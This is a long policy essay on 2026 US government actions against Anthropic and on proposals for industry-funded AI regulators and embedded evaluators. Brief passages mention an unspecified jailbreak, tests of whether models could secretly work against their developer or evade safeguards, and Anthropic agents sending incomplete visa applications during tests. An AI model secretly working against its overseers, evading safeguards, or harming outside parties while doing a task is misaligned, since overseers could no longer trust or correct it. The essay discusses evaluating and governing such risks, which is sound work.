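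The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. In the same period, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The 2 June order had made early review voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products and would have found it hard to refuse such a request.

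Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic wanted its customers back, and Rozenshtein suggests that the government feared a long ban would weaken confidence in the American AI industry. But other developers cannot learn from such a settlement which weaknesses will get a model shut down, or what repairs will get it restored. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before the restriction ended, which left judges little time to rule.

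### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without first publishing a draft rule for public comment. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

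The legal question depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. The clearest candidate is the models' weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model, so an export control on the weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

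A second possibility is that the answers themselves are exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory could justify blocking some answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models and no category of answer.

Harvard Law Review doubts that access to the running model counts as a release of technology, because a user types a question and receives a reply without seeing the weights, design or code. In 2016 the department said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, since it reveals nothing. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology,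 which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so access can give away some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule exempts finished software programs, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from them to the source code. The comparison is imperfect, because distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Even so, the letter barred foreigners from asking even a single question, far fewer than distillation requires.

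The letter also fits poorly with one of the provisions it cited, which concerns military intelligence work by users from listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under the letter, a French nurse in Ohio on a temporary visa would have lost access, though she has no connection to any of those countries. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It suits powerful AI better but does not settle whether using a model is an export.

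Sanctions law can cover some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech argued that a model's answers fall under that exemption. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The argument will matter again if the department sends another such letter before Congress changes the law.

### The Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic

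Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic kept those two restrictions but gave up most of the others. It argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

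On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain designation is for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive military systems. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

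Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

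Anthropic's main constitutional argument was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for what they say. A company claiming retaliation must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government can then try to show that it would have done the same anyway. A four-page Pentagon memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Michael finished the memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

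Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, suspended the sanctions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can see. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a hearing. The designation also broke the statute, which required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and his department had no record of which alternatives it had considered. The law gave him no power to stop contractors' unrelated business. Lin rejected a separate claim about the separation of powers.

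On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Hegseth's use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act for the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

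| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A supplier's limits on functions the government needs, even without malice |
| Evidence against Anthropic | No basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Due process claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Present effect | Designation permanently blocked | Designation in force |

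The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory alter them through updates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the installed model would stay the same but its replacement might refuse more tasks. Testing would probably reveal a general refusal to help with weapons, though it might miss one that appeared only in rare conditions.

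On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

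National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the decision may let the government use this power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. If so, a developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance could lose defence contractors as customers, even if a court accepted that its motives were good.

### Speed, secrecy and national security

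One advantage of executive action is speed. An ordinary regulation takes months or longer because an agency must publish a draft and consider comments on it. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, that would have been far too slow.

Secrecy can also be necessary. Publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers use it before the developer fixed the flaw, and perhaps against other models that share it. Officials may also have classified evidence about who is trying to exploit a model.

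Courts defer most to the executive in military matters. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, supports much of Trump's agenda, but people of any party could make this objection. Hegseth complained that unelected executives wanted a veto over the armed forces. One could ask those executives Estlund's question, since being right about the dangers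 of autonomous weapons would not entitle them to make defence policy.

These arguments justify only part of what the executive did. The need for speed might excuse an order without notice on 12 June, but that excuse weakens with each day without a hearing. A judge with a security clearance could have read the details of the jailbreak in private while the department published its legal basis and the standard it was applying. The Pentagon could have kept Anthropic from influencing military policy by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

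### Presidential regulation

Legal scholars had described this style of government before it reached AI models. In *Presidential Regulation* (2025), Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman examine cases in which presidents use their own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Some of these powers come from the Constitution, and others from broad statutes on trade, emergencies and national security. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that presidents prefer these powers partly because courts review a president's acts less strictly than an agency's. Presidents are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public and explain their rules.

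They give four reasons for the growth of presidential regulation. Congress is deadlocked, and lawyers on the right and the left have developed broader theories of presidential power. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules. Finally, judges defer to presidents on foreign affairs, and it is often unclear where foreign affairs end and the domestic economy begins. In the June letter, for example, the department treated a chatbot's replies to people living in America as foreign trade.

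Trump's February post fits Meyer and Sitaraman's definition better than the June letter does. Within days of the post, agencies across the government had cut off Claude, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had designed to work at some distance from the president. The June letter came from an agency using a statute that Congress had written for it, but the result was similar because that statute exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin could apply the act to Hegseth's designation, which is partly why Anthropic won a ruling on the Pentagon's reasons but not on the reasons for the June letter.

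Meyer and Sitaraman consider presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary rules, and they do not think a president's election makes up for this. According to Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, they reason that legislation requires compromise among representatives from the whole country, and that people affected by an agency's rule have a right to comment on it. But a president who regulates directly can choose which companies and experts to listen to. Their examples include Joe Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate AI, so the criticism applies to both parties.

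A Cato Institute commentary applies standards much like Fuller's to the June letter. Anthropic, not the government, told the public about the order. Nobody in the industry seems to have expected it, the legal authority was doubtful, and other laboratories with comparable models received no letter. The commentary quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who dislike Anthropic's approach to regulation, also objected. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they predict that arbitrary, unexplained controls will make companies delay new models.

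EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, adds that the controls kept security teams from using the best models to find flaws before attackers did. That would be a harm even if the Commerce Department acted in good faith. EFF also suspects that the letter was another attempt to punish Anthropic. Hegseth's public celebration of the letter lends some support to this, but he did not write it, and nobody has shown that the Commerce Department shared his motives.

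Such a threat gives the government an advantage in negotiations even when its legal position is weak. A company loses customers from the first day of a shutdown, but a court may take months to decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic fought the Pentagon for half a year before winning a final ruling, and it still cannot sell freely to defence contractors. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, in which case the public would never have learned whether the threats were legal.

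### The Accord and the task forces

The administration has since built a more regular system, though it still relies mainly on agreement. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* says that it commits them to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though Trump has called it "morally binding". But the June letter showed that the government had other ways to put pressure on a developer.

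On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the role of the federal government. Clayton wants the public to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026), and the Force is considering whether to make developers report incidents.

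The Force's charter is less ambitious. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force will leave risk management mainly to the industry and look for improvements that existing powers allow. Mandatory reporting for every developer would probably need a new law. In the meantime, Clayton has been giving instructions informally. After Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, he says, the government immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. The request was sensible, but another official could use the same method to ask for something the law does not require.

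The Force's membership raises questions about impartiality. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair, and Hegseth is a member. Sacks, who publicly defended the June letter, takes part from outside the government. If the Force recommends giving the executive more power over developers, Anthropic will have good reason to wonder who would use that power.

Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law and is investigating AI developers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Ferguson therefore helps shape the president's policy towards an industry that his agency is investigating. This arrangement could give the FTC access to other agencies' technical knowledge. It could also let the White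 House offer a company leniency in the investigation in return for cooperation elsewhere, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases on AI, keep offices from working against each other and write guidance on prosecutions. It also takes over the work of a group the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same department may therefore choose which AI companies to prosecute while suing states that want to regulate those companies.

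If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation, file charges or settle. Advance notice could prevent two offices from bringing contradictory cases and let inexperienced prosecutors learn from specialists. The founding memo does not expressly give the task force the power to approve cases. National Law Review still expects notification to slow investigations and to give companies' lawyers another office to approach, much as Nvidia's lawyers approached the Commerce Department over Megaspeed. Political appointees could also learn of a case before a court or the public did, and if they discouraged it at that stage, there might be no public record of it.

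One safeguard would be to record each notification and any reply, and let the department's inspector general or a congressional committee review the records later. If prosecutors dropped far more cases against signatories of the Accord than against other companies, reviewers could ask why. A difference would not prove favouritism, since signatories might be more careful, but at present outsiders could not measure it.

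### Penalties for political slant

Chatbots answer political questions, so an official who controls penalties for AI could use those penalties to influence what people read. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) explains. The leading example of a dogma that models should not promote in the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is diversity, equity and inclusion.

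The order sets a condition on government purchases, so a developer that fails to meet it can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else. This makes it much milder than China's rules on political content, and governments have a fair interest in buying tools that do not mislead their staff. But the Pentagon dispute also began as a disagreement over the terms of a purchase, and it ended with a ban that covered contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. In his post announcing the sanctions, Trump called Anthropic radical left and woke, although the two uses in dispute had nothing to do with the political slant of Claude's answers.

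In the same month, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, similarly threatened to use his state's consumer protection law. He demanded documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The legal theory has some basis, because companies can deceive customers by advertising a biased product as neutral, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion. Bailey would have to send the same demand when a chatbot ranked Biden last to show that he was enforcing a general rule.

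An agency could test neutrality in a similar way. Suppose it puts 200 pairs of questions to each chatbot, and the questions in each pair differ only in which party they mention. One model treats Democrats more favourably in 30 pairs, and another favours Republicans in 30. A neutral rule has to treat the two models alike, even if people disagree about whether 30 is too many. If the agency cancels only the first model's contract and cannot point to another difference between them, it is enforcing selectively.

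Such a test would miss subtler bias, like a model's choice of which facts to mention, and whoever writes the questions could slant them. Publishing the questions and every supplier's scores would let others check for both problems. It would also help a company that lost its contract to prove selective enforcement in court, which would require showing that the agency had kept an equally biased rival.

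## Industry-funded regulators and independent evaluators

Governments can also leave much of the policing of AI to private bodies. Such bodies can pay higher salaries than a public agency and often know the industry better, but they tend to rely on money or access from the companies they police. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let private evaluators work inside their companies. The head of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release.

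At first, a private body has power only over people who agree to its rules. A club, for example, can fine or expel its members because they accepted those terms when they joined. A private body's power becomes public when a law requires people to join it or get its approval to do business.

### How FINRA gained public powers

The usual model for a private AI regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit company that regulates American stockbrokers and charges them fees to fund its work. Stock exchanges were already disciplining their own members in the early 1930s, and FINRA's chief executive told Congress that lawmakers deliberately built on that system rather than rely on a federal agency alone (Cook, 2023). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the exchanges, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended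 this supervised self-regulation to brokers who traded outside them.

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how the SEC's role grew. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep its power in reserve, like a shotgun behind the door, and hope never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the rules and punishments of the industry's self-regulatory bodies. FINRA, which took over policing brokers in 2007, writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. It can also expel a firm, which may put the firm out of business because brokers can hardly work without belonging to FINRA.

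The US Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to a private body. Courts accept private help with enforcement if public officials supervise it and make the final decisions. In a 2024 case involving the broker Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Frazier expects the same difficulty with AI. A loosely supervised regulator may use public power without being accountable to the public, but each approval and appeal that Congress adds reduces the speed that made a private body attractive.

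### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a "Standards Body" for AI under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because good staff and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not say who would choose them.

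The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tried to get around its safeguards, or showed signs of deception.

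At first, developers would be consulted on the tests, which is risky because a company that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually but sets no date. Testing would be voluntary until it had proved effective, after which a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. He does not say who would decide when to make that change. If every model passed in the first year, supporters could conclude that the models were safe, while critics could conclude that the tests were too easy.

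In a serious enough situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. This would be a much greater power than testing, and an agreement to slow down could raise problems under competition law. The 30-day review, like the NSA review proposed in Congress, would not have covered OpenAI's test in July.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Fortune (2026) calls the plan politically astute because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped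 to have the new body working before the end of the year. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the plan among the ideas under discussion.

Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in its field. The federal cybersecurity agency might oversee one body, and the health department might oversee another that handles biological risks. The private bodies would write standards and run tests, but only public officials could compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a release. This would make it easier to keep private power within constitutional limits. However, a developer of a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, and developers could look for the most lenient one.

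### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes competing private regulators. A government commission would license them if they had the necessary skill and were independent of industry. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort (for compensation for wrongful harm) over what customers did with its models.

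Suppose a fraudster uses a certified developer's chatbot to trick a pensioner out of her savings. She could sue the fraudster if he could be found, but she could not sue the developer. Ball points out that she could not sue the telephone company either if the fraudster had tricked her by phone. He also argues that juries are poor at writing safety standards and that legal fees and other costs take about half of what tort cases pay out.

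The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over an attack like July's. Ball suggests legislators could also end the protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million. That would keep some legal pressure on developers to prevent the largest disasters.

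Competition could lead developers to choose the laxest regulator. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove protection from all the developers it had certified. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. The threat would be less convincing if one regulator certified most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose every leading developer to lawsuits at once.

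Ball's scheme is voluntary, so a developer willing to risk lawsuits could stay outside it. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California will soon begin to designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. California's approach resembles Ball's licensing commission, because the state decides who is qualified to check a developer's work. But developers who can choose among approved organisations still have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

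### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models, internal records and some staff. Amodei pledged in September to bring in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It links the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four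 firms*.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
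| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of tests for misbehaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

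Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored an alarm, Apollo could publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

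Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. It also says it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

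In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, who need to hear from employees who know of problems.

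Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, although the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators, who would use their own money. Anthropic would pay no fee for these trials but would still control access.

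Anthropic has compared METR's six researchers to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a public agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can warn Anthropic and publish a report, but the announced terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The six researchers can still find serious faults in the parts of the lab they examine, but those findings would reveal little about the other parts.

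### Capture theory and how to prove capture

An enforcer is captured when those it is meant to police steer it towards their own interests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. A rule that costs each customer a few dollars may earn a handful of companies millions, so the companies lobby for it while most customers do nothing. Part of his evidence came from American states' weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, and to set stricter limits where railways had more short-distance traffic to lose.

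Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people allege regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone who alleges it to explain what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about. Without evidence of the industry's intent and action, a lenient decision might be an honest mistake or the result of too few staff.

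FINRA's record is better evidence of weak enforcement than of capture. The law professor Andrew Tuch read its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, which cites the study, reports that member firms paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, about 59% of its operating revenue. But a low number of cases does not show that the bankers caused it, and the SEC may have handled some misconduct itself.

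Some critics accuse FINRA of going easy on brokers. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that one of FINRA's proposals would make hiring bad brokers only "a little bit costlier", according to InvestmentNews' *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers*. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, accuses FINRA of neglecting investor protection for decades but still considers the regulator worth fixing (*Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems*, 2026).

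But many brokers would like to escape FINRA. One technology executive told The Daily Upside (*Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*) that the firms he hears from would all prefer to report to the SEC, which has fewer rules. Companies would presumably be happier with a regulator they had captured. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017) describes FINRA as largely unaccountable to the industry as well as to the public.

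Credit-rating agencies offer stronger evidence that payment affects judgment. These private companies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and American financial rules have relied on their grades since the 1970s. The agencies once charged investors but later began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that were riskier or expected to bring higher fees.

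Later failures were far more costly. In 2011 the official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Fees probably contributed to these errors, although the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

Changing who pays auditors can make them more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a field experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI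 evaluation would be harder to organise this way, because rechecking a safety assessment takes much more skill than repeating a pollution measurement.

### A small pool of evaluators

METR takes no fee from the developers it evaluates, so the rating agencies' problem does not apply to it directly. But evaluators can do little without access, so wanting to be invited back puts pressure on them much as a fee would. Wijk and colleagues admitted feeling that pressure while drafting their report on the July attack.

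Organizations in this field also share people and funders with the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that has supported Redwood Research. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic and has to keep each company's secrets from the other. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). These restrictions may reassure developers, but they also prevent the people best informed about the industry's risks from discussing everything they know.

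An evaluator's independence can also change quickly. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI mainly provided training data for AI. Four months later, Meta bought nearly half of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

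None of these ties proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, and former employees may know better than anyone where a developer is likely to cut corners. One way to look for bias is to have two evaluators examine the same models, one chosen by the developer and the other picked at random from a list of qualified organisations. If, across 20 models, the developer's choice reported 5 serious faults and the randomly picked evaluator reported 15, outsiders would have good reason to distrust the lower count, though they would still have to check that both evaluators had the same skill and access.

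Ball suggests requiring the staff of private regulators to sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on the staff. These rules would reduce financial conflicts of interest but also shrink the already small pool of qualified candidates. They would do little about shared beliefs, since people who have spent years in the same research community may overlook the same danger even if none of them owns stock.

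### Objections from Sacks, Steele and Better Markets

David Sacks thinks an AI version of FINRA would be a government regulator in disguise. "I call it a DMV for AI," he said in August, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. DMVs, the American offices that issue driving licences, are notorious for their queues, and Sacks expects AI models to wait for approval in the same way while China moves ahead. He also calls the idea "pure regulatory capture".

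Part of his argument follows from Stigler's. Suppose that preparing a model for review costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of annual sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $100 million. The large developer might therefore welcome the rule because it hurts a small rival more than it hurts the developer itself.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including most work by start-ups and universities. Anthropic answers similar accusations by pointing to the exemptions for small developers in laws it has supported. But Ball expects any given AI ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If the body raised its thresholds as the leaders advanced, a small company could release, without review, a model with abilities that had counted as dangerous a year earlier. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would close this gap. It would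 also subject more small companies to review over time, although the large developers' fees could pay for their tests.

Open-source developers have a further reason to worry, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If models with dangerous abilities needed reliable safeguards to pass, open-weight models with those abilities could never pass. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, but they could not change that. The body would have to decide how much danger justified keeping a model closed, which is partly a moral question.

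Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worries instead that a private body would be too weak by itself. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, he accepts self-regulation as one part of AI policy but "never the entire thing". He also warns against a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to an agency with decades of experience, neither of which exists for frontier AI. They quote Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. Better Markets expects an AI version without such an agency to be weaker still.

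Hassabis proposes federal oversight, which answers part of this criticism. Supporters can also argue that industry money pays for work that governments often leave undone. FINRA's revenue was $1.62 billion in 2024, whereas the EU's AI Office has 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. But industry can also fund a public regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a public agency that supervises many American banks, gets most of its funding from fees that those banks have to pay.

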